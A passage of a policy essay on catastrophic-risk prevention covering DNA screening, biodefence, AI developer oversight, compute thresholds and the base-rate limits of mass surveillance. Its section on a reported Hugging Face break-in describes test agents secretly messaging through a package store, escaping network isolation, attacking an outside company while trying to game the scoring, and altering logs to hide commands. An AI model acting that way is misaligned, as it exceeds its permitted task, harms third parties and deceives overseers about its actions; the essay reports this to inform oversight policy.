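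Screening also has technical weaknesses. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian work at Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that campaigns for screening, but they say in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) that new laboratory methods have made the usual checks insufficient on their own and that AI could help people evade them. They are backing stricter checks and better software, and they want to secure other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens. They accept that screening may one day prove less robust than they had hoped.

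Some dangerous orders would get through even if DNA screening met its targets. Monrad and colleagues want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If exactly 80 per cent screened and nine in ten of those recognised a dangerous order, 28 per cent of such orders would get through when customers chose suppliers at random. That would be a serious obstacle for one attacker, who would also risk arrest. But if ten attackers placed one order each, the chance that at least one got the DNA would be 1 − 0.72<sup>10</sup>, or about 96 per cent. That attacker would still need the skill to turn the DNA into a weapon, so screening helps most while few people have that skill.

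### Checks on people and limits on research

Staff checks deal with insiders, whom screening largely misses, but they can't cover undeclared laboratories. They also don't stop a government that wants biological weapons, since it can vet its scientists for loyalty to the programme. Biopreparat's employees, for example, had security clearances.

Bostrom suggests going further and discouraging amateur biology, for example by requiring a licence. Licensing would subject hobbyists to safety rules and might reduce accidents. Someone planning an attack would not apply, but the lack of a licence would give the police a reason to intervene before they could prove what the laboratory was for.

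Limits on publication are meant to keep instructions from people who could follow them but could not have worked them out. In 2011 two teams announced that they had made bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board first asked them to leave out details and then, in 2012, changed its mind. The Dutch government made one of the teams apply for an export licence before it sent its paper to an American journal. These responses were improvised after the scientists had finished the work, and by then many people knew roughly what they had done.

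It is more effective to decide whether to allow an experiment before it begins. In July 2026 the White House published a policy on high-risk research in the life sciences. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, as saying that some research is "too risky to pursue" and that researchers, institutions and funders will have to answer for how they assess risks. This approach is close to what Kemp recommends and has the same weakness, since somebody has to recognise the danger in time. Other countries may also allow what the United States forbids, and controls that are too tight could delay a vaccine.

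### Detecting an outbreak early

Early detection doesn't prevent an attack, but it works the same way whether an outbreak came from a terrorist, a weapons laboratory or an animal. Doctors can report unusual illnesses, and laboratories can test sewage for a pathogen's genetic material, often finding it before many people have gone to hospital.

Acting early helps because outbreaks grow quickly. If infections double every four days, they double three and a half times in two weeks, so a government that acts two weeks earlier will face about one-eleventh as many.

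Tests for known diseases can miss a new one. Laboratories can avoid this by sequencing all the genetic material in a sample, but this costs more, and someone has to notice the unfamiliar sequence among thousands of harmless ones. A disease that spread silently for months could infect a large part of the world before anyone looked for it. A warning also doesn't help if governments ignore it. Many had several weeks' notice of Covid-19 and used the time badly.

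Wastewater testing also complicates the distinction between mass and targeted monitoring. Like mass surveillance, it covers everyone who uses the sewers, suspected or not, but a sample from a treatment works mixes the waste of thousands of people and identifies none of them. Testing the drains of a single house could reveal information about the people who live there.

### Vaccines, respirators and clean air

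The remaining defences try to stop people from catching the disease. They too work regardless of who released it.

Britain approved a Covid-19 vaccine in December 2020, less than 11 months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Several governments and vaccine makers hope to cut this to 100 days for the next pandemic. An infection that doubles every four days would double 25 times in 100 days, so one case could become more than 33 million. Factories would then need more time to make billions of doses. Other measures would therefore have to slow a fast pandemic before a vaccine could end it.

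Respirators and clean indoor air can protect people from airborne germs even if nobody knows in advance which germ to expect. A respirator is a close-fitting mask that filters the wearer's air, and some designs last for months. A country that stocked enough of them for nurses, farmers, power workers and lorry drivers could maintain its food and electricity supplies during a pandemic. Ventilation, filters and germicidal ultraviolet lamps remove or kill airborne germs indoors, and they work without anyone having to remember to use them. None of these measures would stop a disease that spreads mainly by insects, food or touch.

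The law does little to spread these defences. Regulators in the United States, the EU and Britain decide which vaccines and medical masks companies may sell, but none has a general requirement for existing buildings to install filters or germicidal lamps. Public funding isn't secure either. In August 2025 the American health department announced that it was winding down nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the type developed fastest against Covid-19.

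### Has AI made an attack easier?

Several of these defences depend on biological weapons remaining difficult to make. A chatbot that could guide a beginner through the laboratory work would weaken those defences.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether chatbots help novices with laboratory biology. Their 153 participants had little laboratory experience, and most were undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory on tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. All could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading chatbots from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests.

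The chatbots made no clear difference. Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). With nine successes in total, the trial could detect only a very large effect, so Hong and colleagues afterwards pooled the results of all five tasks. They estimated that chatbots made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Chatbots could have slightly reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

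The trial is reassuring about those chatbots but less reassuring about what beginners can do, because nine people with hardly any training finished the core sequence in eight weeks without a teacher. However, they had a well-stocked laboratory and didn't need to hide their work.

There is also reason to expect newer models to help more. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any chatbot. Homeland Security Newswire summarises an analysis of the transcripts by SecureBio and RAND, two research organisations, which found that the chatbots frequently gave incorrect advice. AI companies can fix wrong answers, whereas better advice would not have helped much if the novices had failed only because they lacked hands-on practice.

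The models in the trial are now more than a year old. In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and its assessment concerns actors with money and expertise more than the man with the warehouse. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models, so the effect of these models on novices is largely unknown.

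### Can protection replace surveillance?

The writer Maxwell Tabarrok thinks free research would protect humanity better than a panopticon. He argues that dangerous technologies have antidotes, such as a vaccine for an engineered virus. In terms of Bostrom's urn, he says, having more people draw balls at once makes it more likely that an antidote arrives before the danger or with it, and drawing faster shortens the wait if the antidote comes later.

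The first part of the argument is correct, but the effect it describes gives very little protection. If an urn of 1,000 balls contains one danger and one antidote, and balls are drawn one at a time, the antidote comes out first half the time. If balls are drawn two at a time, the danger and the antidote come out together with a probability of only 1 in 999, which raises the chance of safety from 50 per cent to about 50.05 per cent. The handfuls would have to be very large to make much difference.

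Speed matters more, but a defence must also be installed once it has been invented. If an antidote normally takes ten years to invent and 20 years to install around the world, doubling the pace of research shortens the dangerous period from 30 years to 25. Critics of Tabarrok also point out that an attacker may need to use a weapon only once, in one place, while the defence has to be working everywhere beforehand. Tabarrok answers that an invention counts as an antidote only if it is powerful and cheap enough to counter the danger. That answer protects the argument by definition, but doesn't show that such antidotes will exist.

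The critics overstate the asymmetry for contagious diseases, because a defence can stop an epidemic without protecting everyone. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. The outbreak shrinks if people prevent more than two-thirds of those infections. Clean air that halved transmission would cut that number to 1.5, and respirators that halved it again would cut it to 0.75. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, people would have to prevent well over 90 per cent of infections. A germ that does not spread between people is harder to block in this way, but one release of it could hardly kill a billion people.

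Protections such as air cleaning would be spread unevenly, so an epidemic that died out in Zurich might still devastate Lagos. Uneven coverage would be a worse problem for surveillance, because a country that watched all its citizens would still be exposed to an attacker abroad. Cleaning its air would give it some protection whatever its neighbours did.

Protection also guards against natural pandemics, laboratory accidents and state weapons, which surveillance of the public would mostly miss. Tabarrok is probably wrong that faster progress will provide this protection on its own, because clean air benefits strangers as well as the person who pays for it. Governments would have to buy or require much of this protection.

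### What discovery would leave only mass surveillance?

Bostrom imagines a discovery that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials. Such a discovery would not by itself make mass surveillance the only defence left.

Preventing a biological attack would require watching everyone only if someone found a way for one person to make a pandemic agent alone, by following simple instructions, with ingredients and equipment too common to restrict. If the recipe needed even one unusual ingredient, sellers could watch for people buying it instead. The agent would also have to spread too quickly or too silently for early detection to contain it, and affordable vaccines, respirators and clean air would have to fail against it. The recipe would have to be public already, or so easy to rediscover that limits on research could not keep people from finding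 it.

Even then, mass surveillance would work only if preparations for an attack looked different from ordinary activity. If a camera couldn't show whether a flask in someone's kitchen contained yeast or a dangerous pathogen, surveillance would fail too.

No known technology meets all these conditions. Synthetic DNA still comes largely from identifiable companies, and the novices in the 2025 trial relied on a laboratory someone else had equipped. But some of the conditions could become true quickly as AI improves and DNA synthesis moves from companies to machines on laboratory benches. Respirators and clean air, like a surveillance system, may have to be in place before somebody makes the discovery, but they would be useful even if nobody made it.

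## Who needs to be watched to reduce the danger from AI?

A developer could lose control of its own AI system, or a government or company could use AI to seize power. Either could cause a catastrophe, even if AI never helped an amateur make a pathogen.

### Three dangers

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the intentions of the people running it and they cannot stop it. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of Apollo Research, distinguish three degrees. A "deviation" does some harm but is relatively easy to contain. A "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard to contain, and a "strict" one is permanent and can end in human extinction.

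The danger of a seizure of power comes from AI that works as intended. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI could do their jobs, whoever controlled it would need the consent of far fewer people, and might set up a tyranny nobody could remove.

| Danger | Who could cause it | Where monitors would have to look |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A developer, by mistake | Training runs, internal tests and systems in use |
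| Seizure of power | A government, or the heads of an AI company | Military and official uses of AI, secret models, and the people who can give the strongest systems orders |
| Misuse | Small actors | Access to models, and the materials an attack needs |

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 risks. On average, they estimated a 21.5 per cent chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years if nobody took further precautions. Concentration of power was also among the five most severe risks. The experts thought developers and governing bodies were most responsible for reducing these risks, and users and the public were most vulnerable to them.

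That supports Kemp's view of who ought to act, but it is weaker evidence about who is dangerous. The survey's category of "dangerous capabilities" covers both malicious users and systems that escape control. The survey's threshold for catastrophe, such as a million deaths or a $100 billion loss, is also far below Bostrom's.

### A handful of developers

The first two dangers arise mainly where the strongest models are, and few organisations can afford to train such models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training runs at hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. A developer also has to pay for experiments and running the finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026.

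At the end of 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used computing power equivalent to 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The figures are uncertain, and DeepMind's could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Almost all the computing power behind the leading models is in the United States and China, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*.

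Watching only these five developers could miss a large training run by somebody else, because Epoch AI estimates that together they had access to less than half of the world's AI computing power. The owners of the hardware are easier to cover. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 per cent of it, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so the companies that supply those chips could also report large projects.

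Large data centres are hard to hide. The one Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, is an investment of about $35 billion and has a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts, according to Epoch AI. That is comparable to the output of a large nuclear reactor. The most advanced chips come mostly from one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. For now, computing power is a choke point, as plutonium is for nuclear weapons.

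### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by itself. Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI was running them to test how well its models could hack.

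In the test, ExploitGym, each agent must exploit a weakness in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI gave the agents weaker safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to see what they could do. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some tasks were impossible, but the agents rarely gave up. OpenAI meant them to work separately and without the internet, but they found a way to leave one another messages in a system that stored software packages, and then used flaws in that system to get online.

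METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many already had a way to work out the code, but they wrongly believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained it. Breaking into Hugging Face therefore gained them nothing. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their task but joined in anyway.

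Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the storage system. Engineers rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and the tests resumed. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, four days before OpenAI connected the break-in to its own agents.

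The agents took credentials and a limited amount of private data, so the break-in was probably only a deviation on the scale used by Stix and colleagues. It is weak evidence that AI could end civilisation, but good evidence about where to look for a loss of control. If everyone in California had worn a freedom tag, the tags would have recorded engineers starting a routine test, while the useful warnings were in OpenAI's logs.

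OpenAI expects many other models to have similar abilities soon, including models that anybody can download. The next such attack could therefore come from a much smaller organisation, though running hundreds of agents for days takes a lot of computing power.

### How to monitor a developer

Governments and outside researchers could watch developers in several ways, and each has gaps.

| Measure | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
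|---|---|---|
| Reports of large training runs | Who is building a powerful model, before it is ready | A developer may lie or stay just below the reporting threshold |
| Tracking chips and data centres | Undeclared facilities and smuggled chips | Inspectors may find the chips without knowing what they are computing |
| Outside audits | Whether a company follows its own safety rules | The company often chooses and pays the auditor |
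| Embedded evaluators, who work inside the company | What unreleased models do in internal tests | They may depend on the company's goodwill |
| Protection for whistleblowers | What managers hide from everyone else | An employee has to notice the problem and trust the protection |

METR's investigation was a brief trial of embedded evaluation. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received about 1,300 records of what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI decided which dates they could examine, excluded its own response to the incident from their remit, and could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions but acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.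 Inspectors with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about discouraging companies.

The investigators also had too much material to read, and relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable. The agents had worked out how to make a record show a different command from the one they had run, and METR found small falsifications in about 7 per cent of the records it evaluated. Inspectors would therefore need logs that the models cannot alter.

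METR now wants independent investigations to find the causes of serious incidents, according to The Decoder. Investigators would ask, for example, whether a particular training run had rewarded the bad behaviour and whether the developer's remedy would work. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

### What the law requires

The European Union has stronger powers over developers than the American government. Its AI Act requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict their sale, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, as Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for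 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

The break-in exposed a possible gap in the Act. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such incidents. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply if a model escapes and affects the European market. On that interpretation, regulators could act only after a developer had failed to contain its model.

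The Commission also struggles to find out what has happened. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* says that the Commission plans formal proceedings against both companies, possibly in December 2026 or January 2027. Anthropic had disclosed that its model attacked three organisations during tests.

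The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI safety. In July 2026 members of Congress introduced one bill that would require independent evaluations and incident reports, and another that would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*, 2026). Some states have acted on their own.

Illinois's law, SB 315, requires yearly audits by independent third parties, according to Edinger (2026) in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the law, large developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and must protect whistleblowers, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* gives the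 law's revenue threshold as $500 million a year. A small company with a very capable model could fall below this threshold.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that it is one page long. The companies promised to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and let an independent committee of the board review the results. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

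The promises have since become more specific. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said the companies would hire their auditors by the end of the year and aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies can still choose their auditors, and no regulator can fine a company merely for breaking the accord.

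These schemes mainly address loss of control and misuse. They would do little to stop a government from seizing power, since it could order a company to remove a safeguard or ignore what the auditors found. Courts, legislators and journalists would have to watch how the government used AI, and they could do that only if the government did not control them.

### How long will the choke point last?

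Monitoring a few developers works only while powerful models are expensive to build, and researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power.

The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model of that size, at a cost of $500 million. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, producing the same capability five years later will take about 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations (5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 3<sup>5</sup>). If it improves sixfold a year, it will take about 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> (5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ 6<sup>5</sup>). The table holds the price of computing constant.

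| Years later | Operations, threefold a year | Cost | Operations, sixfold a year | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million | 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | $500 million |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10<sup>25</sup> | $19 million | 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $2.3 million |
| 5 | 2.1 × 10<sup>24</sup> | $2.1 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> | $64,000 |
| 7 | 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> | $230,000 | 1.8 × 10<sup>21</sup> | $1,800 |

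These costs leave out salaries, data and failed experiments, so a small group would need more money than the table shows. But the group could copy methods that others had already tested.

Legal thresholds soon become outdated at these rates. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Training a model with the capability in the example would take fewer operations than that after about three and a half years at the slower rate, or a little over two at the faster one. Lowering the threshold would bring many more developers under the rules. Even without a lower threshold, Epoch AI projects tens to hundreds of models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations by 2030.

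Recent models offer a rough check. In Epoch AI's index of capabilities, Grok 4, released in July 2025, scores 147.4. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released about half a year later, scores 148.2 and used an estimated 86 times less computing. The estimate for Grok 4 is speculative, and the comparison exaggerates the general trend because GPT-5 scored 150 with far less computing than Grok 4. Kimi K2.5 used about 11 times less computing than GPT-5, though that estimate is also speculative.

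### Models that anyone can download

A small actor doesn't need to train a model if somebody else gives one away. Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download the numbers that make it work and run it on their own hardware. Once thousands of people have copied a model, the company that released it can't withdraw it the way it could close a customer's account. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that people can also remove the safeguards.

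In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that since January the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in hacking ability may be somewhat longer. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten. In October Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, found that GLM-5.2, a leading open-weight model, was still significantly worse at hacking than the strongest closed American models. If these estimates are right, a developer that keeps a dangerous model closed delays the spread of its capabilities by only months.

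Running a strong model may not require a data centre either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the performance of the leading models within a year or less.

Open-weight models also have legitimate uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents.

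Someone still has to decide to release each model. Training a strong model remains expensive, so few companies can do it, and governments could target their monitoring at these powerful actors by requiring tests before release. But American rules alone would not be enough, because many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. The White House's voluntary review of new models also apparently leaves out open-weight ones, The Next Web reports.

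### Restrict computing or build resilience?

One response is to monitor computing more widely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that fears a superintelligence would kill everyone, published a draft treaty in 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and require monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips would have to move to a declared facility that inspectors could visit.

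In the sixfold example, after about three and a half years the dangerous capability would need fewer operations than the ban allows. To prevent this, MIRI's draft would also restrict research into more efficient training. That would mean monitoring researchers as well as machines, which is difficult because checking what someone is thinking about is much harder than counting chips.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that trying to keep powerful AI from spreading would concentrate power, require increasingly drastic controls and leave society badly exposed when the controls failed. They would rather strengthen defences that limit harm whoever has the technology. They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so both camps would keep some oversight of developers.

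Software security shows both the value and the limits of resilience. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost about $1,000. The browser's maker could reduce this danger by delivering fixes faster, without monitoring anybody. But not everyone can respond so quickly. One critic of open-weight models told The Next Web that a hospital can't change tactics in a week, as a gang of extortionists can.

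Another form of resilience is to give each AI system only the access it needs, which Stix and colleagues recommend especially in the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They expect some malfunctions even if developers learn to give AI the right goals, so these limits would have to be permanent.

Resilience looks most promising against criminals who use older AI models, because defenders can use newer ones. It is much less reassuring against a superintelligence that could outwit the defenders, since they might not get a second chance. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will become that powerful, while MIRI thinks it probably will, and this explains much of their disagreement about policy.

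*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a danger that restrictions on training would not address well. AI might cause many smaller harms that gradually weaken institutions, until an otherwise manageable shock leads to a permanent collapse. No single training run would be to blame, so inspectors would not know which one to stop.

### When would controlling computers mean watching people?

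Inspecting data centres and checking the identity of customers who rent thousands of chips are both forms of targeted monitoring. Most people neither run data centres nor rent chips on that scale, so they would hardly notice the rules. As the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model falls, monitoring would have to cover more people.

If an H100 performs about 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second during training, 16 of them could carry out 6.4 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations in about 116 days. So after five years of sixfold annual improvement, MIRI's limit on clusters would still slow down someone who wanted the dangerous capability. After seven years, a single chip with enough memory could do the work in less than two months. If the improvement were threefold a year, reaching that point would take more than 11 years.

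By then an inspector would have to watch small companies, university departments and eventually people with powerful computers at home. A register of who buys the fastest chips would still be fairly targeted, but requiring every gaming computer to report what it was calculating, or searching everyone's devices for forbidden models, would be mass surveillance. A remote search could also miss a machine without an internet connection.

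Companies that host AI models already face a version of this problem. OpenAI has around a billion users, and using software to check all their conversations for dangerous requests would mean monitoring many innocent people. These people could avoid the monitoring by using another service, but somebody planning an attack could do the same or download a model.

Even cheap AI would not necessarily require watching everyone. Someone who used it to make a pathogen would still have to get past DNA screening. For attacks that need only a computer, the case for mass surveillance would depend on whether a model running on an ordinary machine could devastate civilisation despite better defences. Bostrom's cameras would be a poor way to find the user of such a model, since they would mostly show someone typing. The authorities would have to inspect what the computer was doing.

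## Could mass surveillance find the few people who matter?

Suppose somebody has discovered a weapon that no defence except surveillance can contain, and every state has agreed to monitor its citizens. The system must still pick out the few people preparing an attack from billions who are harmless. Even very accurate software would make a great many mistakes because of the base-rate problem, which is that most alarms are false when the thing you are looking for is extremely rare.

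### The arithmetic of rare attackers

If one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, there are about 8,200 such people among the world's 8.2 billion. Software that flagged 99 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag about 8,100 of them, along with about 8.2 million other people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 8,200 would-be attackers | 8,118 | 82 |
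| Everyone else | 8.2 million | 8.19 billion |

Of every 1,000 people the software flagged, only about one would intend an attack. Bostrom mentions that states without universal monitoring could take the extreme measure of jailing anyone who seems, on unreliable evidence, to have more than a 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He thinks that after a few great cities had been destroyed, the public would probably support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Police who arrested everyone the software flagged would jail about a thousand innocent people for every real plotter.

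False alarms also make the search less effective. An officer who has looked into 900 harmless people may give the next one only a glance.

How much the 82 misses matter depends on the weapon. If each of them killed 150,000 people, about 12 million would die. That would be horrifying, but it is only 1 per cent of Bostrom's threshold for devastation, so the system would have saved civilisation. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, 82 misses would be far too many. Even if each of the 82 had only a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.99<sup>82</sup>, or about 56 per cent. Bringing that down to 1 per cent would mean missing only one of the 8,200. Engineers could make the software more sensitive, but it would then usually flag more innocent people.

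The example is unfavourable to surveillance in assuming that all 8,200 people could use the weapon. If only one of them had the skill, the system would have a 99 per cent chance of flagging that person, which would be an enormous benefit. But controls on materials and equipment also work best when few people have the skill to get around them, so mass surveillance might then add little.

### What governments found in telephone records

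The best-studied case of mass surveillance is an American database of telephone records. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected nearly all the call records of certain telephone companies and kept them for five years. After Edward Snowden revealed this in 2013, officials said that the agency's surveillance programmes had helped stop more than 50 terrorist plots.

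The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014), by contrast, found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the telephone database had made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. The Board, an independent government agency, studied documents and received classified briefings, and it recommended closing the programme. Two of its five members dissented, partly because they thought the majority had taken too narrow a view of the programme's value.

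Bergen, Sterman and colleagues (2014) used public evidence instead in *Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists*, a study for the New America Foundation. They collected the cases of 225 people linked to or inspired by al-Qaeda whom the American authorities had charged with terrorism offences, or who had died before being charged. They searched court records and news reports to find out how each investigation began.

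| How the investigation began | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tip from family or the local community | 40 | 17.8% |
| Informant | 36 | 16.0% |
| Report of suspicious activity by somebody else | 19 | 8.4% |
| Intelligence from the CIA, FBI or others | 18 | 8.0% |
| Routine police work | 12 | 5.3% |
| NSA surveillance of foreigners abroad | 10 | 4.4% |
| The suspect publicised his own extremism | 9 | 4.0% |
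| Bulk telephone records | 4 | 1.8% |
| NSA surveillance under an unknown power | 3 | 1.3% |
| Nobody prevented the plot before an incident | 12 | 5.3% |
| Unclear | 62 | 27.6% |

All four people in the telephone records row were part of one case. A taxi driver in San Diego and three others had sent about $8,500 to al-Shabaab, a Somali militant group, and there was no plan for an attack. Officials had defended the database as a way to save time, but the FBI waited two months after the NSA's tip before tapping the driver's phone.

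The security law website Lawfare called the study "fatally flawed". Its sample leaves out plots that the NSA may have helped other countries to stop, and it can't include plotters whom nobody noticed. If telephone records had started all the unclear investigations, the share they started would rise from 1.8 to 29 per cent. That is very unlikely, since officials fighting to save the programme had strong reason to publicise its successes.

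Bergen and colleagues think American officials' failure to understand or share the data they already had was a bigger problem than a shortage of data. For example, they note that officials knew before the September 11 attacks that two of the hijackers were in the United States.

### Reviews that found a benefit

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was more favourable in its second report, published in July 2014, on the NSA's surveillance of foreigners abroad. It judged the programme valuable and found that in about 30 cases it had been the first source to reveal unknown terrorists or plots. But analysts had to choose particular foreigners to monitor, so the programme was much closer to targeted monitoring, although it also collected the messages of Americans who were in touch with them.

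Britain's agencies also collected telephone records in bulk, and in 2016 the country's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation concluded that they had good operational reasons for it. He had studied about 60 cases, many of which the agencies could not discuss in public. His verdict may have differed partly because the British used their data far more. MI5 made 20,042 applications for communications data in 2015, whereas the NSA started its searches from only about 300 phone numbers in a year. The British agencies also used the data for more than counter-terrorism.

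The British review is good evidence that bulk records can help investigators. It is weaker evidence that they can help find strangers, because analysts mostly began with a number or person they already suspected and then traced the contacts. Tracing contacts works well against a network, but it would not find someone who was not under suspicion and told no one about his plans.

To find such a person, software would have to recognise suspicious patterns in everyone's data. In 2008 a committee of the US National Research Council considered whether data mining could identify terrorists automatically, and concluded that this was neither feasible nor desirable as a goal. There had been too few terrorists to reveal a reliable pattern, and most unusual behaviour has an innocent explanation. The committee relied on expert judgment rather than a trial. AI has improved enormously since then, but better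 software does not by itself supply more examples of attackers to learn from.

### Would cameras do better?

The poor results of the American telephone database don't show that the cameras in Bostrom's High-tech Panopticon would fail. Physical preparations may be much more distinctive than telephone calls, particularly if the weapon needs unusual equipment.

In other ways the task would be harder. People who want to devastate civilisation are rarer than ordinary terrorists, so at the same accuracy a larger share of the alarms would be false. No recordings exist of anyone successfully preparing such an attack. Engineers could train the software on footage of actors, but only after someone worked out what the preparations would look like. Few people knew about the American telephone database before 2013, but attackers would know about the cameras and could practise hiding what they were doing.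 Image-recognition software is also notoriously easy to fool.

### Asking questions and checking twice

A false alarm needn't lead to an arrest, because an officer can first watch the recording and question the wearer.

Checking false alarms would take few officers relative to the world's population, which is a good reply to the worry about cost. Suppose the surveillance software produced 8.2 million false alarms every day and each took an officer five minutes. The work would fill about 680,000 hours a day, or roughly 85,000 officers' eight-hour shifts. An average person would get a call about once every 1,000 days.

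Calling people is less convincing as a way to catch attackers. A man growing a pathogen can say he is brewing beer, and the call would warn him that somebody had noticed. An officer would often need to check the answer independently, for example by testing what is in the flask.

Another possibility is to check everyone twice. The table assumes that both checks are as accurate as the one above and that their mistakes are independent.

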